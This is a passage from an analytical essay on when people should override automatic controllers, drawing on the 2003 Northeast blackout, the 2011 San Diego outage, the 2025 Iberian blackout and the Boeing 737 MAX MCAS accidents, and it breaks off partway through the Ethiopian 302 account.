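| 14:32 | AEP: Star–South Canton had opened and reclosed | They had seen nothing at their end |
| 15:19 | AEP: its relay confirmed the event | No alarm, so no problem |
| about 15:35 | Perry: a voltage spike, with meters still swinging | Something was wrong, but probably on someone else's system |
| 15:36 | MISO: losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line | They did not realise that Hanna–Juniper was already out |
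| 15:45 | Tree crew: a tree had caused a fault on Eastlake–Juniper | Confusion, because that line was still carrying power |
| 15:45 | AEP: Star–South Canton was out | They checked the breakers and found them open |
| 15:56 | PJM: Sammis–Star was over its emergency limit | They could not confirm it and thought AEP had lost lines |

The operators could have checked most of these reports on their own screens, because the telemetry was still accurate. They did not check Star–South Canton until 15:45. Until then, they compared callers' reports with their alarms and trusted the alarms.

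FirstEnergy's operators gave the silence of their alarms far too much weight. AEP and Perry each had their own instruments, so their reports were independent evidence. Much of the apparent evidence against those reports came from one failed computer system, which also drove many of the paper charts in the control room. The chart pens drew flat lines while the servers were down, and the task force found no sign that anyone noticed. FirstEnergy had no wall map showing which lines were in service. The operator responsible for voltages worked across the hall from those watching the lines, and they kept separate handwritten logs, so nobody put all the clues together.

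Some of the clues were poor. The tree crew had seen the fault on Hanna–Juniper but named the wrong line. AEP itself decided at 15:20 to treat the reading from its substation as a "fluke". The operators also expected low voltages on a hot afternoon. Nobody could fairly have been expected to deduce the whole situation from the 14:32 call, but by 15:36 several callers with no connection to FirstEnergy's computers had reported trouble.

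The lack of alarms was itself a sign that the alarm system had failed. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a July 2004 report by the industry's reliability council, scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived in the time it took the operators to suspect a fault. If alarms arrive independently at an average rate of 40 every 90 minutes, operators should expect about nine in any 20 minutes, and the chance of getting none is $e^{-8.9}$, or about 1 in 7,000. Real alarms come in bunches, which makes a quiet spell more likely than that, but half an hour without one should still have prompted someone to check. But people are bad at noticing when something fails to happen, and FirstEnergy had no second program to report that the alarm program had stopped.

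NERC puts the delay at more than 90 minutes. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, an operator told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating". This is the first clear record that an operator suspected the computers. A control-room log entry for 14:14 mentions the loss of alarms, but the operator may have written it later.

The computer staff and operators discussed shutting down and restarting the whole system, a step that fixed the alarms when they took it the next morning. They decided against it at the time because they would have had even less information during the restart, a sensible choice with the grid already in trouble.

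### How much load, and by when

The operators had about an hour to prevent the blackout, from the loss of the first line at 15:05 to the loss of Sammis–Star. The longer they waited, the more customers they would have had to cut off.

Simulations by the task force suggest that cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts (MW) of load in the Cleveland and Akron area before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service later, although the Star–South Canton line might still have hit a tree. Closer to the end, the simulations put the cut needed at 1,500 MW, made at any time before 16:05:57. Silverstein, one of the investigators, said that with such a cut the failure "would have been a local Ohio problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

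That figure leaves almost no margin. In the simulation, it reduced the load on the Sammis–Star line from 120% of its rating to 101% and raised the voltage at the Star substation from 90.8% of normal to 95.9%, just above the lowest suitable level of 95%. The task force warned that by 15:46 even a large cut might have come too late. NERC gave higher figures of 2,000 MW after the loss of Star–South Canton and 2,500 MW after equipment failed at the West Akron substation at 15:59. To be reasonably sure of success, an operator would have needed to plan for NERC's figures.

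Load shedding costs roughly the same whether or not it turns out to have been necessary, so the rule for when to do it is slightly different from the rule for overriding a controller. If $C$ is the load cut, $L$ the load that a blackout would cut off, and $p$ the probability of a blackout without shedding, a cut that is sure to work is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The blackout cut off 61,800 MW, so a 1,500 MW cut would have been worthwhile if the chance of a blackout was above 2.4%. If the cut had only an even chance of working, the threshold would be about twice that. Nobody in Ohio could have known that the blackout would reach New York, but if the operators had counted only FirstEnergy's own load of about 12,080 MW, the threshold would still have been about 12%. At around 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that it looked as if they were losing the system. Someone who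 believed that should have wanted to shed load, even if they seriously doubted what the screens showed.

### Why nobody ordered it

Until about 15:45 FirstEnergy's operators didn't know they had an emergency. After that they had about 20 minutes, but no quick way to cut enough load. The company's emergency plans were mainly for power shortages, which develop slowly. It would ask the public to use less electricity, then rotate power cuts between districts, largely by sending people out to operate switches. From the control room, operators could disconnect only a few blocks of customers. Other companies had similar gaps. *Electrical Blackouts*, an essay written soon after the blackout for Issues in Science and Technology, calls the ability to shed load a "patchwork" and notes that some control centres couldn't do it manually at all.

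After the blackout, NERC ordered FirstEnergy to be able to cut 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of an order. If FirstEnergy had been able to do this in August 2003, a supervisor who recognised the emergency at 15:45 would have had about ten minutes to decide whether to order the cut.

NERC's policies gave FirstEnergy and MISO the authority to shed load and required them to do so when necessary. But FirstEnergy had no criteria for declaring an emergency and never declared one, and MISO had left much of the monitoring to its member companies. AEP and PJM could see the overloads, but those were on another company's network. They began arranging to cancel 350 MW of power sales that were adding to the flow, a procedure that usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. Canceling the sales would have barely helped, because most of the power on the overloaded line was serving local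 customers.

An operator who cuts power to a large part of a city also has to justify it, and if the cut works, there is no blackout to prove it was needed. The task force worried that operators would hesitate for fear of lawsuits or retaliation. But there is little sign that anyone at FirstEnergy weighed those risks, so not knowing about the problem and lacking the equipment probably mattered more that afternoon.

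### What the relays did

After 16:05:57 the outcome depended on relays, and in the task force's judgement no operator could have stopped the cascade. For about three minutes, the grid settled after each loss. Then, in the two and a half minutes from 16:10:36, thousands of automatic events broke it into pieces. The final stage of the 2025 Iberian blackout was also too fast for people to intervene.

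A line relay detects a short circuit by dividing voltage by current to get the line's *apparent impedance*, $Z = V/I$. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so $Z$ falls, and the relay opens the breakers. The relay's most distant setting, *zone 3*, reaches well past the end of the line as a backup in case another relay or breaker fails. At this setting, the relay waits a second or two to give the nearer equipment time to act.

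A severe overload can produce the same low impedance reading as a distant short circuit. At the Star substation, the voltage was about 91% of normal while the Sammis–Star line carried about 120% of its rated current. The impedance was therefore about $0.91/1.20$, or 76%, of its value at normal voltage and rated current. There was no short circuit, but the measured impedance had fallen within zone 3, so the relay disconnected the line, as it was set to do. The loss of the line led to the blackout.

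Relays disconnected thirteen other important lines in the same way over the next five minutes. Without them, each line might have carried its overload for 20 or 30 minutes before it heated up and sagged into something. One smaller line, Dale–West Canton, had survived for about 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. The task force thought that a slower decline, lasting 15 minutes to an hour, might have given operators time to shed load. FirstEnergy's operators were still blaming AEP at 15:56, so the extra time would have helped only if they, or someone with authority over them, had understood what was happening.

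Other protection acted too early or too late. Some generators shut down when the voltage fell to 90%, although their motors would not have stalled until it fell much further, and losing them made it harder to supply the surrounding area. Starting at 16:10:39, automatic low-frequency shedding cut about 1,750 MW of load around Cleveland. This was more than the task force estimated would have saved the grid, but it came nearly five minutes too late.

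The relays did limit the damage. They protected lines and generators so that companies could use them to restore the grid. Relays on the long lines between Pennsylvania and New York opened quickly and kept the collapse from spreading south. Low-frequency shedding also helped keep the power on in most of New England.

### Eleven minutes in the Southwest, 2011

On 8 September 2011 a 500-kilovolt line in Arizona disconnected, and eleven minutes later the whole San Diego area had lost power. The outage affected about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. The federal energy regulator and the reliability council (FERC and NERC, 2012) found that the grid should have survived the loss of that line, as it had several times before. On that hot afternoon the grid was not N-1 secure, meaning that the loss of a single component could cause cascading outages. The operators didn't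 know this because their models left out parts of neighbouring networks.

Power from the lost line shifted to smaller lines and transformers. Two transformers in California's Coachella Valley had an emergency rating of 110% of normal load, and relays disconnected them at 127%. That narrow gap left operators no time to reduce the load themselves. The regional reliability coordinator issued no instructions during the eleven minutes, and the companies took only limited action.

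Even with the ten-minute load-shedding capability that NERC had required of FirstEnergy, shedding load would have taken almost all the available time. Operators could have intervened usefully earlier by starting more generators near San Diego in case the line failed. FERC and NERC concluded that better studies and real-time tools might have led the operators to do so.

### The standards since 2003

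In 2003 NERC's rules were voluntary. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, and federal regulators approved the first large set in 2007, so some were in force when San Diego lost power. Regulators have revised the standards several times since.

TOP-001, the main standard for companies that operate transmission grids, requires them to act to keep their part of the grid reliable, directly or by instructing others. They must also assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. IRO-001 gives reliability coordinators a similar duty to act, and companies must follow the coordinators' instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. EOP-011 requires emergency plans that include manual load shedding fast enough for the emergency.

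The rule that most directly addresses FirstEnergy's failure is in TOP-010, which since 2018 has required a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm processor has failed. IRO-018 requires the same for reliability coordinators. These monitors detect a stalled alarm program, but not a network model that leaves out an important line, which was one of the problems in 2011.

PER-003 requires certified operators, and PER-005 requires companies to train them systematically. Operators responsible for the most critical limits must also train for emergencies using simulation. FirstEnergy's operators had NERC certificates in 2003 but had never trained on a simulator. PRC-023 restricts when relays may disconnect a line because of heavy load. Under its most familiar option, a relay must not disconnect a line whose load is at or below 150% of its highest seasonal rating for loads lasting about four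 hours.

NERC's standards cannot protect an operator from being sued. The task force asked legislatures to shield anyone who sheds load under approved guidelines, and to state publicly that doing so is not a sign of failure.

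## The Iberian blackout of 2025: correct manual actions and a collapse too fast for people

Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, the power flowing through the Spanish grid swung back and forth in two episodes. Unlike the operators in Ohio in 2003, the Spanish operators noticed the problem, and they followed an agreed procedure until the swings died away. Ten minutes after the second episode ended, the voltage began rising so fast that generators across Spain disconnected automatically. All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in less than a minute and a half.

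The steps that stopped the swings were reasonable, but they also raised the voltage and made a collapse more likely. When the collapse came, it was too fast for anyone to act by hand.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate the blackout. The panel published its account of the facts in October 2025, as ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) describes. It published its findings on the causes in March 2026, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) summarises them.

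### Voltage and reactive power

The current in a European grid alternates 50 times a second. In each cycle, any coil or capacitor connected to the grid takes in energy and gives it back twice. Engineers call this exchange *reactive power*. It does no net work on average, but it affects voltage. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage.

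Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that a power line behaves like both at once. For each of a line's conductors, the reactive power it produces is roughly

$$Q \approx \omega C V^2 - \omega L I^2$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $I$ the current, $C$ and $L$ the line's capacitance and inductance, and $\omega$ a constant set by the grid's frequency. The voltage stays fairly steady, so the first term hardly changes, while the second depends on how heavily the line is loaded. Suppose the two terms are equal and the current then halves. The line now absorbs only a quarter as much as before, and the other three quarters of what its capacitance produces go into raising the voltage. Anything that lightens the load on a grid's lines therefore tends to raise its voltage.

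Operators counter this with *shunt reactors*, large coils that they connect to the grid to lower the voltage. A reactor is either connected or not, so it changes the voltage in steps. Generators in conventional power stations can absorb or produce reactive power smoothly, controlled by an automatic regulator. Both kinds of equipment have to be near the problem, because sending much reactive power over a long distance requires too large a voltage difference between the two ends.

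Wind and solar farms can also control voltage through their inverters, as they did in Portugal. Spanish rules instead required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they generated. When a Spanish solar farm cut its output, it absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage even if it was already too high.

Spain's voltage limits also left little room for error. Its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid was allowed to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The highest permitted voltage was therefore at or just below the level at which generators could disconnect.

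### Two oscillations and four remedies

Wind and solar made up about 70% of Spain's generation that morning, much of it in the south-west, where few conventional plants were running. A plant due to help control voltage there had dropped out the evening before, and Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had not replaced it. That left fewer large generators controlling voltage than on any other day of 2025, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's big electricity companies, paid for the review by EPRI, an American research institute. At one point that morning, the voltage moved by about 45 kV in five minutes, and overvoltage protection cut off some large consumers.

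The grid also oscillated. Bialek compares a grid's generators to weights hanging from a web of elastic strings. Disturbing one weight makes them all bob up and down, and normally the movement soon fades.

The first oscillation lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, at 0.63 cycles a second, and stayed mostly within Iberia. It was a *forced* oscillation, meaning that something kept driving it, and investigators traced the source to the converter controls of a power plant. The second lasted from 12:19 to 12:22, at about 0.2 cycles a second. It was a well-known natural oscillation in which Iberia's generators swing against those of eastern Europe.

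Operators in Spain and France took four main steps.

| Step | Purpose | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect ten power lines | Tie the generators together more firmly | Each line carried less, so the voltage rose |
| Cut exports to France by turning down southern plants | Reduce the power crossing long, weak connections | Lines carried less, and the plants absorbed less reactive power |
| Disconnect some shunt reactors | Raise the low voltage and improve damping | Less equipment was pulling the voltage down |
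| Switch the direct-current link with France to a fixed flow | Stop the link from imitating an ordinary line | No direct effect on voltage, but Spain kept exporting as it lost generation |

The last step was an override because it replaced an automatic response with a fixed setting. Red Eléctrica (2025) described it as highly effective. The other three steps were interventions that did not contradict any controller.

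After the oscillations stopped, the operators began to deal with the side effects by reconnecting reactors, which helped to steady the voltage. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that, according to the panel, the voltage was below 420 kV at 12:32:00 and there was no notable oscillation.

### How good the operators' decisions were

The operators had strong reasons for their actions. A growing oscillation can disconnect power stations or split a grid, so waiting for the swings to fade on their own would have been risky. The French and Spanish companies had agreed on the procedure in advance, after studying an oscillation in December 2016. The voltage also stayed within its permitted range while the operators worked.

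EPRI is more critical than the panel, which judged that the remedies worked. EPRI estimates that the *damping ratio*, which measures how quickly an oscillation fades, was at or below 1% during both episodes. Good practice is to keep it above 5%. After each cycle, about $e^{-2\pi\zeta}$ of the swing remains, where $\zeta$ is the damping ratio, so a swing of 0.2 cycles a second halves in about 11 seconds at 5% but takes nearly a minute at 1%. EPRI reads the low figures as a sign that the remedies were relatively ineffective. That is too strong a conclusion, because EPRI took the measurements while the oscillations were under way, and a forced oscillation won't fade while something is driving it, however good the damping.

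EPRI's stronger argument is that operators can change the grid faster than contingency analysis is updated. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of direct-current equipment. Over the whole morning they made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage, and they switched one southern reactor six times in three hours. Contingency analysis typically runs only every five to fifteen minutes, so an operator who makes two dozen changes between runs is relying on results for an earlier grid configuration.

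According to pv magazine, the panel found that operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. The voltage on their screens could look acceptable while the grid was running out of ways to keep it there.

Red Eléctrica asked for lower flows to Portugal and for more thermal plants to start up, as Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) recounts. Portugal's operator agreed to reduce the flows from 12:45 at the earliest, and the quickest thermal plant needed about 90 minutes to start. EPRI asks why nobody called on hydroelectric plants, many of which start quickly, can control voltage and have equipment for damping oscillations. Some had shut down that morning because of market prices. In recordings that Endesa gave EPRI, Red Eléctrica's operators acknowledged a shortage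 of voltage control in the south and said the market's *merit order*, which ranks plants by price, was an obstacle to getting more. It isn't clear from the recordings whether they thought they had the authority to ignore it.

Each of the four steps was probably right, given what the operators could see after noon. The better opportunity came earlier, when the voltage was already swinging and there was still time to start more plants. A supervisor who started them at 11:00 would have paid for generation that might not have been needed. Anyone who orders load shedding faces the same difficulty.

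Experts also differ on how much the remedies contributed. Bialek writes that they caused the rise in voltage that set off the disconnections. The panel treats them as one of several causes. This fits the timeline better, because the voltage had settled by 12:32. But the remedies left the lines lightly loaded and some reactors disconnected, which made the grid less able to absorb what came next.

### Seventy-nine seconds

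From 12:32:00 the voltage rose at many points in Spain. Large wind and solar plants were reducing their output, by about 500 megawatts (MW) over 48 seconds, and so absorbed less reactive power. Smaller plants and rooftop panels were also disconnecting, some for reasons investigators never established.

| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected on overvoltage | 355 MW |
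| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnected in several provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | cascade under way |
| 12:33:21 | Ordinary lines to France disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected, leaving Iberia isolated | |

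Each plant that disconnected had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power and loading the lines. Without it, the voltage rose and pushed the next plant towards its own limit.

Much of the automatic protection did more harm by disconnecting these plants than it would have done by leaving them connected. Until 12:33:18 the voltage on the transmission grid was below Spain's 435 kV limit, and the panel found that protection at some plants was set to act below the level the rules required. But nobody in the control room could have overridden these controllers, because they were spread across privately owned plants and acted in fractions of a second.

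Operators could have connected more reactors. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand. ENTSO-E says this required "processing time" but doesn't say how much. EPRI's count gives a rough estimate of 25 seconds per action, based on the 24 actions in the busiest ten minutes it describes. At that pace, operators who began at the first rise in voltage could have connected three reactors before the grid lost synchronism 79 seconds later. If they had begun when the Granada transformer disconnected, they would have had 22 seconds, not quite enough for one. Several people working at once might have gone faster, but the estimate leaves out the time needed to notice the problem, decide to act and choose a reactor.

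The emergency would also have been hard to recognise in the first minute. The voltage had been rising and falling since mid-morning without a collapse, so another rise was weak evidence of a coming collapse. Even some automatic equipment was too slow. The transformers that adjust voltage for local networks typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before their first correction, to reduce wear from responding to brief fluctuations.

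Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents was also suited to slower events. It counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. Spain's voltage spent 16 seconds above 110% of its nominal value, according to a passage of the panel's report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). Neither of the earlier oscillations met the scale's criteria for an incident.

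### Defences built for falling frequency

Both countries' automatic defence plans worked as designed. They relied mainly on low-frequency load shedding, the same kind of protection that acted too late around Cleveland in 2003. This protection is meant for a shortage of generation.

In Iberia the frequency fell because high voltage had already driven generators off the grid. The relays started shedding load at 12:33:19, which reduced the shortage of power but made the overvoltage worse. The disconnected customers' motors and other equipment no longer absorbed reactive power, and the lines that had served them absorbed less of it because they carried less current. Like the operators' remedies, load shedding was a correct response to one problem that worsened the voltage, but the relays, unlike the operators, had no way to take the voltage into account.

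According to Bialek, the investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid. The panel's simulations also indicate that more *inertia*, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe. By the time the frequency fell, it was too late for a frequency-based defence to save the grid.

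No European blackout had started with a fast overvoltage before, which partly excuses the designers, but the danger was known. Six days earlier, on 22 April, the voltage at some places in south-western Spain had risen by about 20 kV in under two minutes and passed 440 kV, and protection systems had disconnected some large users.

### Handing the reactors to a machine

The panel recommended that grid operators switch shunt reactors automatically. Bainbridge made the same argument about failures that unfold within seconds, and the technology already exists. France automatically switches about half of its equipment of this kind. In Sweden in 2022, a fault on the grid lasted seven seconds, and automatic controllers switched 35 devices in quick succession. EPRI credits the controllers with helping to prevent a collapse. Science Media Centre Spain quoted Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board,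 as saying of voltage control that "it's something we've been able to do for decades".

In the simplest version, a controller at the substation measures the local voltage and connects a reactor after the voltage has stayed too high for a set time. In the second oscillation, the voltage swung up and down about every five seconds, and a controller that reacted to each peak would have kept switching the reactor in and out. The delay would have to be long enough for the controller to ignore these swings, but short enough for it to act within the 19 seconds between the first large disconnection and the second. Neighbouring controllers also need to be coordinated, or they may all respond to the same rise and pull the voltage too low.

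Automatic reactors might not have been enough in April 2025. The unused 42% of capacity was spread over the whole country, and only reactors near the trouble would have helped much. Reactors also can't respond as smoothly as a generator or a modern inverter. Even so, automatic switching would have used some of the spare capacity when manual switching could contribute almost nothing.

People would still supervise the controllers by setting their thresholds and delays, checking that they were in service, and blocking them in unusual conditions, such as while restoring power after a blackout. Most importantly, they would watch how much capacity the controllers had left. Automatic reactors can hold the voltage steady until the last one is connected, so operators who saw only the voltage would not notice the approaching shortage. Bainbridge warned that good controllers hide problems in this way.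 The panel wants operators to see their remaining reactive power in real time. It also recommends alarm settings suited to rapid changes in voltage, according to Enlit World.

With those displays, an operator could decide twenty minutes or two hours ahead to start another plant, which is a decision people have time to make. Operators need practice to do this, but Europe has no common requirement for them to train on simulators or earn a certificate. EPRI adds that many existing simulators can't reproduce the fast behaviour of a grid with many inverters.

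### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica (2026) maintains that it did not fail. It points to the two oscillations, at least nine improper disconnections of generation, and conventional power stations that absorbed too little reactive power. The rules require the grid to survive any single failure, and the company argues that no grid could be expected to survive nine failures. It also cites simulations by other members of the panel in which the blackout didn't happen if those power stations absorbed more reactive power.

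The generating companies blame Red Eléctrica for scheduling too few plants. A study commissioned by their association, aelēc, found that the grid was running with only 60% of its usual margin for absorbing reactive power. In Andalusia the available capacity was 7.5% of its potential, according to Strategic Energy's *“The blackout could have been prevented,” states the latest aelėc report* (2025).

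The Spanish government's investigation, published in June 2025, faulted Red Eléctrica for not replacing the plant that dropped out, and some generators for disconnecting before the voltage reached the legal threshold. According to Strategic Energy, the minister, Sara Aagesen, said those disconnections had no technical justification.

These accounts mostly disagree about blame, since a thin margin and poor generator performance could both have been necessary for the collapse. Red Eléctrica goes beyond the evidence when it says the European panel cleared it. The panel stated that it was not assigning liability, and it listed the manually operated reactors, which belong to the transmission grid, among the causes. The generators' position also has a gap, because several large units did fall short of the voltage-control standard. That standard was lenient, since a unit could miss its target up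 to a quarter of the time and faced no financial penalty for missing it more often.

Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, opened sanction proceedings in April 2026, alleging "very serious" breaches by Red Eléctrica and "serious" ones by the large generating companies (CNMC, 2026). The cases were still open when Bialek published his analysis in August 2026.

### Changes in Spain since the blackout

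The largest change is that wind and solar farms can now control voltage by following Red Eléctrica's instructions in real time, instead of absorbing reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. The CNMC approved this voltage-control service in June 2025. By April 2026, plants with a total capacity of 12.5 gigawatts were providing it, including 4.5 gigawatts from renewables, cogeneration and waste, according to Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026).

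Rapid voltage changes continued after the blackout. Red Eléctrica warned the regulator, the CNMC, about them in September 2025, and the CNMC approved temporary rules the next month. The CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) describes the measures, which include making many plants change their output gradually and settling more of the day's schedule in advance. Both reduce the number of sudden changes operators have to handle.

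The government has also added more reactors to the national grid plan, along with *synchronous condensers*, spinning machines that control voltage without generating power. The CNMC wants their operation adapted to fast voltage changes, subject to a cost-benefit analysis. The European panel's recommendations are voluntary. In March 2026 Red Eléctrica promised to carry out those that were within its control and proved feasible, but it did not say whether these would include automatic reactor switching.

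## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018-2019: three crews against the same hidden controller

On three flights between October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor led an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The first crew switched the system off and landed. The other two flights crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The pilots had two switches between their seats that would stop the system at once, whereas Spain's grid operators couldn't have reached the controllers that disconnected power plants in 2025.

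Boeing called the controller the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The company left it out of the flight manual and the pilots' training, so the crews of the first two flights, both with the Indonesian airline Lion Air, had no reason to know it existed. Indonesia's safety agency, the KNKT, investigated the first crash, and Ethiopia's, the EAIB, investigated the second. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations because Boeing is American.

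### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. This made the nose tend to rise at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots call this adjustment *trimming*. A well-trimmed aircraft needs almost no force on the control column to hold its course.

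KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) sets out the logic:

1. One of two flight control computers was in charge on each flight, and it read the angle of attack from the single sensor on its own side.
2. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle was above a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this with electric trim switches on their control wheels.
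4. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed down again if the sensor still showed a high angle.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, according to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). A full activation moved it about 2.5 degrees of its roughly 17-degree range. Boeing assumed that pilots would trim all the way back each time. If they didn't, the next activation started from a more nose-down position. The pilots' switches also moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did, and on the Ethiopian flight the captain needed nine seconds to undo about seven seconds of MCAS trim.

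On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted any nose-down trim. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that protection whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could then stop MCAS permanently only with the cutout switches, either of which cut power to the trim motor. This also disabled their electric trim, so they had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

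### One sensor, many warnings

The faulty sensor, on the captain's side in all three cases, also set off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The sensor corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings too, which triggered warnings that the two pilots' instruments disagreed. None of these warnings concerned the trim, and several suggested that the aircraft was flying too slowly. A pilot could have taken the stick shaker and the low airspeed as separate evidence of a stall, although the same faulty sensor caused both.

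The best clue was the trim wheel, which turns whenever the stabiliser moves. But another automatic function, Speed Trim, often turns it during take-off and climb, so a turning wheel was weak evidence of a fault until a pilot noticed that it kept turning the wrong way.

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Difference between the two sensors | about 20° | about 20° | up to 59° |
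| Pilots in the cockpit | three | two | two |
| Information about this failure | none | none | written instructions |
| Power to the trim motor | cut, restored, cut again | never cut | cut, then restored |
| Trimming by hand | worked | not tried | failed |
| Outcome | landed | 189 killed | 157 killed |

### Lion Air 043: the crew that cut it out

The stick shaker started as the aircraft left Denpasar, Bali, and continued for the whole 96-minute flight. The captain compared his instruments with the first officer's and the standby set, and worked out that his were wrong. He handed control to the first officer and began the checklists. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat then warned him that the aircraft was diving.

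The captain told the first officer to retrim, but noticed that the nose-down trim returned a few seconds after each correction. After the third time, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided this was a *runaway stabiliser*, a fault pilots already had a checklist for, and cut the power to the trim motor. He did this more than two minutes after reporting an instrument failure to air traffic control.

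A few minutes later he restored the power. The nose-down trimming resumed almost immediately, which confirmed his diagnosis, and he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

The captain had more help than the later crews. His first officer's instruments were accurate, a third pilot was watching, and he could think while someone else flew. His decision to continue to Jakarta is harder to defend. KNKT reviewed Boeing's records of 30 flights with a stick shaker warning between 2001 and 2018 and found that only five continued to their destinations.

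In the maintenance log, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. The next crew therefore had no record of the action that had saved the flight. Engineers cleaned an electrical connector, flushed part of the air-data system and released the aircraft. The captain also filed an electronic report saying that the trim had been running the wrong way. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

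### Lion Air 610: the crew that kept trimming

On the next flight, MCAS first activated about two minutes after take-off, when the flaps had fully retracted. The captain began trimming back 11 seconds later. He also had the first officer extend the flaps, which stopped MCAS for almost two minutes. The cockpit recorder picked up no sign that either pilot connected the flaps with the change, and they then retracted them without discussing it.

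MCAS resumed and activated more than 20 further times in six minutes, according to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The captain countered the activations one after another. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for the Airspeed Unreliable checklist and read it aloud while air traffic controllers gave him new headings. The checklist was sensible for the warnings they had, but it didn't deal with the trim.

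Each time the captain trimmed, he made a corrective override that lasted about five seconds. He did this well enough to keep the aircraft near 5,000 feet, which may have made the problem seem less urgent. He then asked the first officer to take over, apparently without explaining how much trimming he had been doing. The trim stood at 5.4 units, each unit being about one degree. The first officer's corrections were too short:

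| Time (UTC) | MCAS trimmed down | First officer trimmed up | Recorded trim | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 units | |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 3.4 units | 65 pounds |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |

The recording stopped at 23:31:54, a minute after the handover. More than nine minutes had passed since the first activation, ample time to use the cutout switches, but the crew had not made the diagnosis that would have led them to do so. The captain's skillful trim corrections kept the aircraft flying but did not help the crew identify the problem.

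### Ethiopian 302: the crew that could not turn the wheel

After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described the symptoms in an emergency directive and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. Ethiopia was among the countries that required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions, though without formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

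The captain, aged 29, had 8,122 flying hours, including 103 on the MAX. The first officer, aged 25, had 361 in total. MCAS activated at 05:40:00, and 14 seconds later the captain trimmed up for two seconds, which was far too short. After the second activation he trimmed for nine seconds. The first officer suggested the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and they cut the power at about 05:40:38. They had correctly diagnosed the problem within 40 seconds of the first activation.

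But they cut the power with the trim at only 2.3 units, down from 4.6 before MCAS first activated. For the next two and a half minutes, they had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. Certification rules quoted by KNKT allow 75 pounds for a short effort with both hands and 10 pounds for a long one.

The aircraft was also accelerating, because the engines were still near take-off power. The first officer tried the trim wheel, gave up within about five seconds and said it wasn't working. The air's force on a surface rises with the square of speed, so at 370 knots it is more than twice what it is at 250. Pulling hard on the column also puts a load on the stabiliser that makes nose-up trimming harder. Slowing down would have helped, but reducing power would have felt dangerous with a stall warning shaking the column and the ground close below.

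At about 05:43:11 they switched the faulty system's power back on too early, undoing an override that had been correct. The captain made two short trim inputs and tried to engage the autopilot. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived.

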